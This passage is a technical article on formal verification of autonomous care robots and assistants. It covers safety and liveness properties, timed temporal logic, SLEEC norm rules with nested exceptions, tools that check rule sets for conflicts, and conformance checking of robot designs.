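# Formal verification and runtime guarantees for autonomous agents that interact with people

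## Human-facing agents and what a formal guarantee says

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to establish that a system behaves as its specification requires. In aircraft control, for example, it can be used to prove that the software is never in take-off mode and landing mode at the same time, and that it can bring the aircraft to cruising altitude. Human-facing agents are harder to verify. These systems, such as care robots, driverless cars and assistants built on language models, choose their own actions and interact directly with the people those actions affect.

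Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues (2020), in *Towards a framework for certification of reliable autonomous systems*, call a system autonomous if it can make its own decisions and act on them without outside supervision. They stress that autonomy comes in degrees, since a robot may plan its own path while a remote operator sets the destination. They also describe what users have given up as tools have changed from hammers to self-driving cars. Someone with a hammer understood why it worked and knew the rules for using it, including when to break them. Few drivers could explain how the brake pedal acts on the wheels, and a person who lets a car drive itself also hands over the duty of obeying traffic law. Such users cannot check the agent's decisions, so they need some other reason to rely on it. A proof can give them one if it is clear what the proof covers.

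Human-facing agents include home-care robots and software assistants. In *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents*, Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2026) describe a prototype home-care robot from a project called ALMI. This mobile robot with an arm helps a user with mild cognitive and physical impairments to cook a pasta dish, and calls emergency support if it detects the user lying on the floor. A software assistant might have access to a customer's email and bank account, and send messages and move money on the customer's behalf.

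### The form of a guarantee

Formal guarantees about either agent share one form:

> If assumptions A hold, every behaviour of model M satisfies specification S.

The specification states exactly, in a formal language, what the agent must or must not do. For the robot, it might be "call emergency support within four minutes of detecting a person on the floor". The model is a mathematical description of the agent, the person and their surroundings, including how long the robot's tasks take and what can interrupt them. The assumptions are conditions on the person or the surroundings, for example that the telephone line works.

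*Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (2016) lists three inputs to a verification tool: a model of the system, a model of its environment and the property to check. The tool outputs yes or no, depending on whether the system satisfies the property. A "no" typically comes with a counterexample, an execution that shows how the system violates the property. In model checking, the tool reaches its answer by automatically examining all the model's behaviours.

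Set notation makes the form precise. Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, treat a property as a set of executions, and a program has the property if every execution it can produce belongs to the set. Write B(M) for the behaviours of the model, and treat A and S as sets of behaviours too. The guarantee is then

> B(M) ∩ A ⊆ S

The formula means that every behaviour of the model that meets the assumptions also meets the specification. It doesn't cover behaviours outside A. It also holds trivially if no behaviour of M meets the assumptions, because the left-hand side is then empty. Assumptions that are too strong can therefore let an engineer "prove" any specification, so careful engineers check that at least one behaviour of M meets them.

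S, M and A can each be wrong while the other two are right, and the proof will go through regardless.

An early rule for the ALMI robot was incorrectly specified. It required the robot to call for help after a user fell, unless the user did not assent, in which case it prohibited the call for a time. As Calinescu and colleagues point out, an unresponsive person cannot assent. A robot that followed this rule would delay calling for help for an unconscious user and would still pass verification. The corrected rule applies the prohibition only to users who respond, so the robot needed a new capability to detect whether a person is responsive.

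Errors in the model are harder to see. Calinescu and colleagues give the example of a design in which the engineers had inadvertently made the robot finish its current task before switching to emergency protocols. The model included this flaw, so the tool returned a counterexample in which the user fell while the robot was fetching ingredients, and the robot made the call too late. If the engineers had left this behavior out of the model, the tool would have reported that the requirement was met, and the real robot would still have been late. Existing tools can generate the robot's code automatically from the verified model, which removes one source of such mismatches but does not correct errors in how the model describes the camera or the wheels.

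Assumptions about people are the least stable part of a formal guarantee. *Formalizing and Guaranteeing Human-Robot Interaction*, a survey in *Communications of the ACM*, notes that people grow less cautious with machines as they become familiar with them, cutting corners and leaving less room around obstacles. A guarantee that relies on the user keeping half a metre away from a moving arm might hold in the first week but not by the third month, even though the robot has not changed. Once the person's behaviour violates an assumption, the agent may still act safely, but the proof no longer rules out harm.

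The same errors could occur with the software assistant. Its specification might forbid transfers without the customer's approval, yet count a general approval from January as consent to a payment in June. Its model might treat a payment as one event when the bank's interface repeats any request that times out. Or the proof might assume that whoever taps "approve" is the customer.

### Traces, safety and liveness

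A trace is the time-ordered record of events in one run of the agent. In the trace that serves as the counterexample for the flawed ALMI design, the robot announces the meal and goes to fetch ingredients, and then the fall detector fires. The robot abandons its errand after three ticks of a one-minute clock. After two more ticks, the user agrees and the call goes out. Theorists usually treat traces as infinite for mathematical convenience, and Alpern and Schneider extend a run that stops by repeating its final state forever.

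Properties of traces divide according to whether a finite record can refute them. A safety property informally states that something bad never happens. Its defining feature is that every violation shows in some finite part of the trace, after which no continuation can put things right. In symbols, P is a safety property if, for every trace σ outside P, there is a point i such that no continuation β of the first i steps brings the trace back into P:

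> σ ∉ P ⇒ ∃i ∀β: σᵢβ ∉ P

An example is the requirement that the robot never drives off while the user is holding on to it. If the robot does so once, the record up to that moment is enough to show that it violated the requirement.

A liveness property states that something good eventually happens, and no finite part of a trace can refute it. However the run has gone so far, some continuation would still satisfy the property:

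> ∀α ∃β: αβ ∈ P

where α is any finite record. "After a fall, the robot eventually calls for help" is a liveness property. A robot that has left its user on the floor for three days has not yet violated it, since it could still call on the fourth.

Temporal logic provides a compact notation for such statements. The operator □, read "always", means that a condition holds now and at every later moment. The operator ◇, read "eventually", means that it holds now or at some later moment. With ¬ for "not", ∧ for "and" and → for "if ... then", the two examples become:

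> □ ¬(driving ∧ userHolding)
>
> □ (fall → ◇ call)

Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor (2026), in *The Infinite, in Finite Time*, examine a formula of the second shape, in which every request must eventually receive an acknowledgement. Any finite record could be followed by endless acknowledgements, which would make the formula true, or by endless unacknowledged requests, which would make it false. Because no finite record can settle the matter, they conclude that a runtime monitor, which checks events against the specification as they occur, will never be useful for this formula.

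Safety and liveness properties also call for different proofs. A safety proof usually relies on an invariant, which is a condition that holds at the start, that every step preserves, and that rules out the bad event. A liveness proof typically relies on a quantity that decreases as the run proceeds and cannot decrease forever, such as the number of steps left before the call.

Neither safety nor liveness is enough by itself. *Hints and Principles for Computer System Design* (2020) notes that code which does nothing satisfies every safety specification. For example, a care robot that never leaves its charging dock satisfies a requirement not to run anybody over but helps nobody. Many natural requirements include both kinds of property, and Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. "Stay with the user until help arrives"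 combines the safety property that the robot does not leave before help arrives with the liveness property that help eventually arrives. The liveness property depends on an ambulance crew, so it can be guaranteed only under an assumption about the crew.

### What a deadline changes

In practice nobody wants a robot that eventually calls for help. People want the call soon, and once the specification includes a number its logical character changes:

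> □ (fall → ◇≤4 min call)

If four minutes pass after a fall without a call, the requirement is violated and nothing later can undo that, so the deadline makes the requirement a safety property. *Hints and Principles for Computer System Design* makes the same point about software that must return a result within two seconds. In the ALMI counterexample, the call does follow, but the requirement is already violated at the fifth tick of the clock.

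This seems to conflict with the remark about the robot that does nothing, because an idle robot misses the deadline. It does so because time passes whether or not the robot acts. Henzinger (1992), in *Sooner Is Safer Than Later*, addresses this by defining safety and liveness relative to a condition such as the progress of time. The condition also matters for proofs, because a faulty model in which the clock can stop at three minutes would meet the deadline even if no one ever made a call.

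Metric temporal logic extends temporal logic by attaching time bounds to its operators. In *Safety Metric Temporal Logic is Fully Decidable*, Ouaknine and Worrell study a fragment that can express both "always" conditions and responses within a time limit. They prove that an algorithm can determine, for any formula in the fragment, whether some behaviour satisfies it. This result is useful to people writing timed requirements for a robot, because a set of requirements that no behaviour could satisfy is a mistake best found before the robot is built.

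A drawback of a deadline is that somebody has to choose it. Four minutes is a judgement about falls and ambulances, and it can't be derived from logic.

### Certainty, probability and recovery

A guarantee about "every behaviour" is absolute, so a single bad trace in the model refutes it. An agent that depends on a camera and a speech recogniser often cannot meet this standard. A probabilistic guarantee replaces certainty with a bound, for example that the probability of a fall going unanswered for four minutes is at most 1 per cent. This bound still allows ten unanswered falls in every thousand, and its accuracy depends on the probabilities in the model, which are estimates.

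Safety and liveness also apply to these properties. *Probably Safe or Live* (2014) replaces the single trace with a tree of possible continuations, each with its probability. "The probability of this outcome is at most one half" is then a safety property, because if the true probability exceeds one half, the tree cut off at some finite depth already shows the excess. With "less than" instead of "at most", the property is neither safe nor live. It is not safe because the probability may approach exactly one half without reaching it at any finite depth, so no finite part of the tree shows the violation. It is not live because in other trees the probability exceeds one half at a finite depth, after which no continuation can satisfy the property. An engineer is unlikely to care about the difference between the two bounds. A more practical difficulty is that nobody observes the tree. A monitor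 in one home observes only a single branch, so one unanswered fall does not refute a bound of 1 per cent.

Reliability and resilience are separate claims as well. Fisher and colleagues define a reliable system broadly, as one that consistently meets its requirements and makes good decisions in all situations, even those in which it should override a rule, such as briefly driving on the wrong side of the road to avoid a crash. Proofs need something narrower. Reliability in the narrower sense is keeping the rules under expected conditions, that is, while the assumptions hold. Resilience is recovering after a disturbance, which may itself have broken an assumption. A resilience claim often has the shape

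> □ (disturbance → ◇≤d recovered)

and it needs a model and assumptions of its own, including a list of the disturbances it covers and a definition of "recovered".

Evidence for one claim is weak evidence for the other. A robot might keep every rule for a year and then freeze at the first power cut, while another might often miss small deadlines but recover from each within seconds. In the ALMI counterexample, the robot fails on reliability because it calls after the deadline, but the late call is still very valuable to the person on the floor. A specification that contains only the deadline treats a late call the same as no call.

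### Proof before use, checks during use

Because the world is hard to model accurately, Michael Fisher, Louise Dennis and Matt Webster proposed in 2013 to separate the component that makes an autonomous system's high-level decisions from the control software beneath it, and to verify only the decisions. They wrote this component as a rational agent, a program with explicit beliefs, goals and intentions, and used a model checker to explore its choices under all combinations of incoming perceptions. For a search-and-rescue robot, they could prove that if it believes it can leave an area, it also believes either that it has found a human or that the area is empty, though its sensors might still miss a survivor under rubble. For a satellite, they could prove that it forms an intention to return to its path once it notices that it has strayed, but not that it stays on the path.

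Proofs about decisions are worth having because, as Fisher and colleagues later argued, certification sometimes has to consider why a system acted as well as what it did. A car that speeds because it has the wrong speed limit on record has a different fault from one that speeds because it calculates that this is the only way to avoid an accident. For the user of a care robot, though, a proof about beliefs leaves a large gap, because the robot may decide correctly given everything it believes and still be wrong in believing that the floor is empty.

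*Formalizing and Guaranteeing Human-Robot Interaction* gives more attention to the person, and arranges the available techniques in decreasing order of exhaustiveness:

- Synthesis generates a system automatically from its specification. It demands the most computation and the coarsest model.
- Formal verification at design time examines a design that engineers have already produced, by model checking or by proof.
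- Runtime monitoring checks the specification while the system operates, so that the robot can shut down or switch to a safe mode.
- Testing, often in simulation, copes with the most complex and realistic systems but provides no formal guarantee.

The authors expect engineers to combine these techniques, since none suffices on its own. Proof before use covers every behaviour of the model, including rare ones that no test would reach, but it doesn't cover anything the model leaves out. A monitor observes the actual robot, including the features missing from the model, but only during the current run and up to the present moment.

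Monitoring also differs from enforcement. A monitor reports, while an enforcer blocks, replaces or adds actions so that the agent keeps to the specification. *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026) enforces nine rules on the behaviour of a humanoid care robot for patients with diabetes in a rehabilitation centre. If the software assistant makes an unauthorised transfer, a monitor can report it, but the customer still loses the money. A gate, which is an enforcer that decides on each proposed action before it takes effect, can refuse the transfer. However, an enforcer controls only the agent's actions, so it cannot prevent the user from falling.

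All of these techniques need a specification, but the *Communications of the ACM* paper found very few formal specifications in research on human-robot interaction.

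## Writing social, legal and ethical norms as formal rules

Norms for a care robot usually start as prose. Calinescu and colleagues list the documents that should inform the ALMI robot, including UNESCO's recommendation on the ethics of AI, the OECD's AI principles, the EU AI Act and the General Data Protection Regulation. These cover principles such as dignity, fairness and transparency, but a model checker cannot check whether a robot respects dignity until someone decides which observable events would count as respecting or violating it. Those decisions determine most of the specification's requirements.

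SLEEC rules are a notation for recording such decisions. Each rule expresses a social, legal, ethical, empathetic or cultural norm in the form "when trigger then response unless exception". Beverley Townsend and colleagues introduced the rules in 2022, along with a method for eliciting them. Philosophers, lawyers and domain experts identify the relevant principles, compare them with what the robot can do and draft a rule. They then check the rule for conflicts and revise it until they find no more.

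### From autonomy to a rule about falls

Writing norms as formal rules begins with the agent's capabilities, because capabilities and norms affect each other. A camera that can recognise a fallen user also raises a privacy question for everyone in the room. Conversely, a robot that can tell when a user is unwell ought to have a way to get help, so a duty of care can require adding a communication channel to the design.

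One principle is that a robot should respect its user's autonomy. The ALMI robot cannot sense autonomy, so the stakeholders chose a concrete proxy for it, the user's assent. Before the robot calls emergency support for a user who has fallen, it should find out whether the user agrees. The stakeholders mapped assent to the robot's voice-recognition capability and named the resulting true-or-false value humanAssents. They then wrote a rule that restricts the call when humanAssents is false.

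Each step narrows the principle of autonomy. Autonomy includes understanding a choice and being free to change one's mind, which a single yes or no does not capture. The speech recogniser may also mishear a user who is lying face down. A proof about the rule assumes that humanAssents matches the user's actual wish, so anyone who relies on the proof needs to know where the value comes from.

A specification in the SLEEC language has two blocks. The first declares events, which happen at an instant and have capitalised names, and measures, which the agent can read whenever it needs them and whose names start with a lower-case letter. A measure can be a yes-or-no value, a number or a position on a scale, such as light, moderate or strong wind. The second block contains the rules, whose general form is

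> when *event* and *condition* then *response* within *time*
>
> unless *condition* then *alternative response*

The first condition, the time limit and the "unless" clause are all optional. An "unless" clause, or defeater, cancels the response or replaces it with another. *Specification, validation and verification of social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural requirements* (Getir Yaman, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) reports that the lawyers, ethicists and other stakeholders who helped design the language strongly preferred "unless" to "if-then-else", which they found harder to read once a rule had several exceptions.

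The running example, a firefighting drone, illustrates two further constructs. If the drone's camera starts while a person is nearby, the drone must sound an alarm within two seconds, "otherwise" it must fly home. The "otherwise" clause applies if the drone misses the deadline, for instance because its loudspeaker is broken. A response can also be a prohibition, such as not flying home for five minutes after the alarm. Prohibitions need a time limit because without one, a single alarm would permanently disable the prohibited event. The notation also suits software. In *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems* (2026), one rule requires a system that has adapted its own behaviour to explain the change within two minutes.

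The elicitation for ALMI, as Calinescu and colleagues describe it, produced three sample rules. In the notation of the language, the shortest is "when SmokeDetectorAlarm then CallEmergencySupport within 2 minutes". Set out by their parts, the three are:

| Rule | Trigger | Response | Defeater |
|---|---|---|---|
| **R1** | MealTime | InformUser, at most 10 minutes later | If userOccupied is true, RemindLater instead |
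| **R2** | SmokeDetectorAlarm | CallEmergencySupport, at most 2 minutes later | None |
| **R3** | HumanOnFloor | CallEmergencySupport, at most 4 minutes later | If humanAssents is false, no CallEmergencySupport for 4 minutes |

R1 reflects care for a user who may forget to eat and respect for a user who is busy. R3 contains two four-minute periods. The first is a deadline for the robot to call, and the second is a ban on calling.

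Feng, Townsend and colleagues (2024) give such rules an exact meaning in *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking*. Each state in their traces has a time, the events that occur at that time and the current value of every measure. If a rule's trigger occurs at time d, the response "E within t" requires E to occur at least once between d and d + t, inclusive, while "not E within t" forbids E throughout that interval. The conditions use the values that the measures have at time d.

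If a user refuses help at the moment of the fall and changes her mind a minute later, R3 still forbids the call for three more minutes. Interpretations of a missing time limit also seem to differ. Feng and colleagues treat it as a limit of zero, so R1 requires RemindLater at once. Getir Yaman and colleagues describe a rule with a two-second limit as a more specific version of the same rule without one, which suggests that in their language the response may come at any time. A robot that puts off its reminder indefinitely would violate R1 on the first interpretation but perhaps not on the second.

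### How nested exceptions resolve

*Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules* (Troquard, De Sanctis and colleagues, 2023) follows the philosopher W. V. O. Quine in interpreting "φ unless ψ" as ¬ψ → φ, which leaves open what happens when ψ is true. The paper justifies this with the sentence "Ana attends the meeting unless she is in Rome". Listeners tend to conclude that Ana will miss the meeting if she is in Rome, but the speaker could add without contradiction that she may still attend remotely.

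For a robot, it follows that "open the curtains on request unless the user is undressed" does not forbid opening them on an undressed user. A rule that is meant to forbid this has to specify what happens in the exceptional case. "φ unless ψ in which case χ" does so, and it means

> (¬ψ → φ) ∧ (ψ → χ)

The difficulty comes when an exception has an exception of its own. In the example that Townsend and colleagues used for their elicitation method, a robot should open the curtains when the user asks, unless the user is undressed, in which case it refuses and explains why, unless the user is highly distressed, in which case it opens them. Write O₀ for the default response, C₁ and C₂ for the two exceptions, and O₁ and O₂ for the responses attached to them. There are two ways to bracket the chain:

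> (O₀ unless C₁ then O₁) unless C₂ then O₂
>
> O₀ unless C₁ then (O₁ unless C₂ then O₂)

Under the first bracketing, the last true exception applies. Under the second, the agent works down the chain and stops at the first false exception, so C₂ counts only if C₁ is true. The results differ when C₂ is true and C₁ is false, because the first bracketing then requires O₂ and the second requires O₀. This doesn't affect the curtain rule, where O₀ and O₂ are the same action, so a user who is dressed but highly distressed gets open curtains either way.

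Both bracketings are in use. Calinescu and colleagues say that the agent performs the response attached to the outermost true defeater. Feng and colleagues group a chain of "unless" clauses to the left, which gives the same result. In an example from Getir Yaman and colleagues, a drone must sound an alarm when its camera starts, unless a person is nearby, in which case it flies home, unless the temperature exceeds 35 °C. They explain that no response is required above 35 °C because the heat suggests a fire, and they do not say that this applies only when a person is nearby. This also fits the first bracketing.

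Troquard and colleagues chose the second bracketing and mentioned the first in a footnote as an alternative. *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* adopts their choice. The paper's prose gives the last clause priority, which sounds like the first bracketing, but the constructor that turns rules into executable form requires O₂ only if C₁ and C₂ are both true. A rule set moved from one tool to another can therefore change its meaning even if its wording stays the same.

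*Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (2026) raises a related problem with treating "unless" as a plain "or" in rules that have several exceptions. The formulas p ∨ q ∨ r and (p ∨ q) ∧ (p ∨ r) are not equivalent. If p is the response and q and r are exceptions, either exception excuses the agent under the first formula, but both must hold under the second.

The choice of bracketing matters for the exercise rule of the rehabilitation robot in *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems*. In paraphrase, the robot must do the following:

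> While the user is not exercising, wait a minute and then move on to the next exercise,
>
> unless the user has fallen short of the planned repetitions, in which case offer encouragement,
>
> unless the robot has already encouraged the user, in which case ask for input on the tablet,
>
> unless the exercises have caused the user physical problems, in which case suspend the session, tell the user so and alert the nurse.

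Suppose a user completes every repetition but strains a shoulder on the last one. The first exception is false, so a robot that stops there waits a minute and shows the next exercise. If the last true exception wins, the robot suspends the session and alerts the nurse. Three exceptions allow eight combinations of true and false, and the bracketings disagree on four of them, including all the ones in this table except the last:

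| Situation during training | Stop at the first false exception | Last true exception wins |
|---|---|---|
| All repetitions done, user injured | Show the next exercise | Suspend and alert the nurse |
| Too few repetitions, no encouragement yet, user injured | Encourage the user | Suspend and alert the nurse |
| All repetitions done, encouragement given earlier, user unhurt | Show the next exercise | Ask for input on the tablet |
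| Too few repetitions, encouragement given, user injured | Suspend and alert the nurse | Suspend and alert the nurse |

The designers deliberately ordered the clauses so that the robot would check for physical problems only after trying encouragement. This was meant to help it tell a lack of motivation from a real difficulty and avoid needless interruptions. They also acknowledge that severe physical problems belong in the robot's main program, outside the SLEEC rules. This division is defensible, but a nurse who reads the rule would probably expect an alert for any injury. The other bracketing is also flawed, because it makes the robot question a user who has done everything it asked, as the third row of the table shows.

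Rule writers can avoid the ambiguity by making each exception imply all the earlier ones. In the exercise rule, the first exception would become "did too few repetitions or is injured", the second "did too few repetitions despite encouragement, or is injured", and the third "is injured". Both bracketings then give the same result in every case, and any injury leads to the nurse. However, the rule becomes longer and harder for non-specialists to read, and readability was the reason for choosing "unless".

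### Checking rules against each other

Rules can conflict even when each one is clear. Feng and colleagues give the example of a robot that must protect a patient's privacy while dressing her, although the patient is claustrophobic and insists on open curtains. Such conflicts are likely when several professions contribute to a rule set, but one person's rules can also conflict. Two kinds of tool are used to find these conflicts.

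The first translates each rule into tock-CSP, a formal language for describing processes that interact over time. An event called "tock" marks each unit of time, and a process describes which events the agent may perform between one tock and the next. FDR, a model checker for this language, then compares the rules in pairs. Two rules conflict if no agent could always obey both, and one is redundant if obeying the other always means obeying it too. Getir Yaman and colleagues chose tock-CSP because the same translation can later be used to verify a robot's design against the rules. FDR's output is hard for lawyers and ethicists to follow, so *Tool for Supporting Debugging and Understanding of Normative Requirements Using LLMs* (2025) adds a language model to help them understand and repair the problems FDR finds.

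Checking rules in pairs can miss a conflict among three rules. For example, one rule requires a robot to call support within 10 minutes of a user's fall, a second requires it to leave the user within 15 minutes of calling, and a third forbids it to leave for 30 minutes after the fall. The robot can obey any two of these rules but not all three, because obeying the first two means leaving by minute 25.

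The second approach examines the whole rule set at once. Feng and colleagues translate the rules into formulas of first-order logic that refer to events and their times. For instance, the rule that the robot must open the curtains within 30 minutes of a request, unless the user is undressed, becomes

> for every request r: ¬undressed(r) → there is an opening o with time(r) ≤ time(o) ≤ time(r) + 30

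LEGOS, a satisfiability checker, then searches for a trace that satisfies all the formulas and one additional statement, which depends on the kind of problem being checked for. To check whether a rule can ever apply, for example, the added statement is that the rule's trigger occurs. If no such trace exists, LEGOS produces a proof of this, which the tool uses to identify the clauses responsible and highlight them for the stakeholders.

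Let L(R) be the set of traces that obey every rule in the set R. Feng and colleagues define the problems as follows:

| Problem | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Vacuous conflict | No trace in L(R) triggers the rule | One rule requires the robot to open the curtains within 30 minutes of a request, and another forbids it for 40 minutes |
| Situational conflict | After some history without violations, the rule's trigger occurs and every continuation breaks a rule | A ban on calling for help is still running when a smoke alarm makes a call compulsory |
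| Redundancy | Removing the rule adds no traces to L(R) | A 30-minute limit for opening the curtains, when other rules require a signal at once and opening within 20 minutes of the signal |
| Over-restrictiveness | L(R) contains no trace with some desired behaviour | The first two rules about the fall, when the robot's purpose includes staying with the user for 30 minutes |
| Insufficiency | L(R) contains a trace with some undesired behaviour | A rule about opening curtains for dressed users that leaves the robot free to open them on undressed ones |

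The last two definitions refer to behaviours that the rules don't mention. Stakeholders have to state the desired and undesired behaviours separately, and the tool compares the rules with that list.

The whole-set check can also miss some situational conflicts. Feng and colleagues search for histories in which one rule's response is already blocked when its trigger occurs, so their method can overlook a conflict that arises through obligations falling due later. Computation time could be another obstacle. Troquard and colleagues proved that deciding whether a set of SLEEC rules implies a given obligation is coNP-complete, even when the rules have no time limits, so no known algorithm is fast on every rule set. This has not been a problem in practice at the size of current rule sets. LEGOS analysed sets of 15 to 39 rules in less than a minute each on a laptop.

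Feng and colleagues tried their tool on 233 rules from nine case studies, including ALMI, a dressing robot, a system that monitors drivers' attention and a drone that detects tree disease. An ethicist, a lawyer, a philosopher, a psychologist, a safety analyst and three engineers had written the rules and reviewed them by hand. The tool still found 62 issues, according to the paper's abstract. The breakdown by type adds up to 68, with 38 insufficiencies, 20 situational conflicts, eight redundancies and two cases of over-restrictiveness. The stakeholders dismissed six further insufficiency warnings as spurious. The tool found no vacuous conflicts, probably because the manual review had already removed them.

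The situational conflicts are the best argument for using a tool, because a human reviewer could easily overlook them. Each involved only two or three rules and depended on the values of two or three measures out of 20 to 33. The driver-monitoring system had eight of these conflicts. Insufficiencies occurred in all nine case studies. To fix the problems, stakeholders mostly added a rule (60 per cent of changes) or refined an existing one (23 per cent), so gaps were more common than contradictions.

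These results come from the tool's developers and their collaborators. The people who wrote the rules also co-wrote the paper, although they worked separately from those who built the tool. No control group debugged the same rules without the tool. The stakeholders said that using it from the start would have saved them at least ten hours of manual review. *LEGOS-SLEEC* (2025) describes a later version with a better interface and clearer diagnoses, which four stakeholders from different disciplines tried.

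### The fall and the smoke alarm

R2 and R3 look compatible at first, since both exist to get help to the user. Suppose, however, that the user falls at minute 0 and does not assent to a call. R3 then forbids the robot to call from minute 0 to minute 4. If the smoke alarm sounds at minute a, R2 requires a call between minute a and minute a + 2. The robot cannot obey both rules if the whole of that period lies within the ban:

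> [a, a + 2] ⊆ [0, 4], which holds when 0 ≤ a ≤ 2

The rules therefore conflict if the alarm sounds within two minutes of the fall. If it sounds at minute 1, the robot must call by minute 3 but must not call before minute 4. If it sounds at minute 3, the robot can call between minute 4, when the ban ends, and minute 5. Calinescu and colleagues give different figures in their prose, where the ban lasts three minutes and the alarm sounds within three minutes of the fall. Those figures don't match the rules in their table, and they are also inconsistent with each other, because a three-minute ban would conflict with R2 only if the alarm sounded within one minute of the fall.

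Their repaired rule, R3′, keeps the trigger and the four-minute deadline of R3 but has a new defeater. The ban now lasts one minute and applies only to users who respond:

> unless ((not humanAssents) and userResponsive) then not CallEmergencySupport within 1 minute

If an alarm sounds during or after the fall, the robot now always has time to call, because the ban ends at minute 1 and R2's deadline cannot come before minute 2.

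The repaired rules still conflict in one case, when the alarm comes before the fall. Suppose the smoke alarm sounds 90 seconds before the fall and the robot has not yet called for help when the fall happens. R2's deadline then arrives 30 seconds after the fall, in the middle of the one-minute ban. This is still a situational conflict under Feng and colleagues' definition. A robot that calls for help as soon as the rules allow avoids it, but R2 does not require the robot to call that soon.

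The shorter ban reduces the time that a conscious user who refuses help can count on without a call, from four minutes under R3 to one under R3′. At minute 2 the robot may now call an ambulance against her stated wishes and still comply with every rule. The stakeholders introduced assent to protect autonomy, and R3′ cuts that protection by three quarters for every user who refuses, in order to resolve a conflict that arises only when a fire alarm coincides with a fall.

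A more targeted repair would keep the four-minute ban but let the smoke alarm override it. Calinescu and colleagues seem to intend this, since they describe an implementation of the robot in which the smoke alarm is a higher-priority trigger than the refusal. But none of the rules states that priority. A further defeater in R3 could not fully express it under Feng and colleagues' semantics either, because R3's conditions are evaluated at the moment of the fall and the alarm may sound later. Either the language would have to be extended to express the priority, or the software that executes the rules would have to enforce it, in which case the checkers' analysis would not cover it.

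R3′ also leaves a gap after the refusal, because it neither forbids nor requires a call once the minute is over. If a user says no and then loses consciousness at minute 2, R3′ places no duty on the robot unless the fall detector reports a new HumanOnFloor event. The new measure userResponsive also brings risks. If the robot mistook a groan for a reply, the duty to call would be cancelled unless the user had assented. A deaf user who does not hear the question might count as unresponsive and be sent an ambulance she would have declined.

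### Disagreement and missing rules

A checker cannot decide whether a refusal deserves one minute or four, because that is a question of values. Calinescu and colleagues expect stakeholders to interpret the same principle differently, sometimes so differently that they cannot agree on requirements. Principles can also conflict in practice, they note, as when transparency impedes privacy or a safety constraint limits autonomy. In their process, development stops if the stakeholders cannot settle on a set of rules. Calinescu and colleagues regard this as a positive outcome because it keeps an agent that could violate norms out of people's homes. They call for deliberative methods to help groups agree on which values take precedence, but these methods still have to be developed.

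The checkers can make a disagreement harder to see because they detect a conflict only if both sides' preferences are in the rules. If a group consulted nobody who values being left alone after a fall, it could write rules that make the robot always call for help, and these would pass every check for conflicts. The check for over-restrictiveness would also find nothing wrong unless somebody had listed "respects a refusal" among the desired behaviours.

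Missing rules present a similar problem. *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* defines a robot's state as ethically respectful when no SLEEC rule is triggered, which assumes that the rule set is complete. Without that assumption, the absence of a trigger could mean either that nothing is wrong or that nobody foresaw the situation, and software that checks only the rules cannot distinguish these cases. The paper therefore lists an incomplete rule set as one way a robot can end up behaving unacceptably with no means of correction.

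In practice, elicitation stops when the participants raise no new concerns. This is only indirect evidence that the rules cover the situations the robot will meet, since the participants may have run out of ideas or patience. In all nine of Feng and colleagues' case studies, including ALMI, which the study classed as already deployed, the insufficiencies came to light after the stakeholders had reviewed and agreed on their rules. The tool cannot certify completeness either, because it tests the rules only against concerns that somebody has written down. Calinescu and colleagues cite Alan Turing's remark that no set of rules can cover what a person should do in every conceivable circumstance. They conclude that it is difficult to determine when a rule set and its defeaters are sufficient, and they list formal criteria for stopping among the open problems.

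## Proving a design correct with the person in the model

Once the rules are consistent, engineers have to prove that the robot's design obeys them. The proof has to include the user because her actions trigger many of the rules and her answers determine which exceptions apply. The method depends on the question. Conformance checking can show that a design never breaks a rule, and model checking of agent programs can show that a robot chooses correctly given its beliefs. If failure is always possible, probabilistic model checking can calculate its probability.

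### Checking a design against a rule

Conformance checking determines whether a design conforms to a SLEEC rule. Engineers draw the design in RoboChart, a diagrammatic language for robot control software. A RoboChart design consists of state machines, which change state when an event occurs or a condition becomes true, and can include time limits. A tool translates the diagram into tock-CSP, the timed language also used to define the meaning of SLEEC rules. The FDR model checker then compares the design with the rule and either confirms that the design conforms or returns a trace that breaks the rule.

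Getir Yaman and colleagues define conformance by comparing traces. Write t↾r for the trace t after deleting every event that rule r doesn't mention, but keeping the ticks of the clock. A design D conforms to r if

> for every trace t of D there is a trace u of r with t↾r = u↾r

and if the measures that r reads have the same values at the same points in both traces.

In the ALMI counterexample, where the robot continues its errand after a fall, deleting the events that R3 doesn't mention removes the meal announcement and the errand. This leaves the fall, five ticks of a one-minute clock, the user's assent and the call. R3 allows at most four ticks between the fall and the call when the user assents, so none of its traces matches the shortened trace. The engineers still need the full trace to find the cause, because the shortened one doesn't contain the errand.

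A rule that applies above 35 °C uses temperature as a measure, but the robot does not need a thermometer because it could get the reading from another device. Calinescu and colleagues point out that standard notions of conformance do not distinguish such readings from the actions of the robot's mission. The definition above therefore allows a design to read extra measures and perform extra events.

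A one-minute clock also makes the result less exact. If the fall happens just after one tick and the call just before another, the two events can be almost five minutes apart with only four ticks between them. A proof of "at most four ticks" therefore guarantees only that the call comes in under five minutes. A one-second clock would reduce the error to a second, but the checker would have to count 240 ticks instead of four, and the measures could change at every tick. Getir Yaman and colleagues saw the effect of longer counts when they checked rules against each other. With all deadlines multiplied by eight, the redundancy check on their largest rule set did not finish within six hours.

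They tested conformance on designs for the firefighting drone and for a robot that helps a physically impaired user dress. The drone's design satisfied one of two rules and violated the other, because the drone flew home on a low battery when the rule required an alarm instead. The dressing robot's design satisfied four of five rules. The checks took 14 seconds for the drone and 863 seconds for four of the dressing robot's rules, on a server with two terabytes of memory.

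These were small parts of the rule sets, which contained nine rules for the drone and 16 for the dressing robot after the experts had removed conflicts and redundancies. The experts had also written rules for capabilities they imagined future versions would have, so the team checked only the rules whose events all existed in the designs. A claim that a robot "complies with its rules" may therefore cover only the rules that the engineers were able to check.

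The dressing robot's one violation involved two calls for help. Separate state machines handled dressing and falls in parallel. In the counterexample, a user falls, a dressing session starts, the user agrees to a support call, and then the dressing is abandoned. The design requires the call to go through within 60 seconds, but the rule about abandoned dressing gives the user two minutes to agree to another attempt and forbids the support call during that time.

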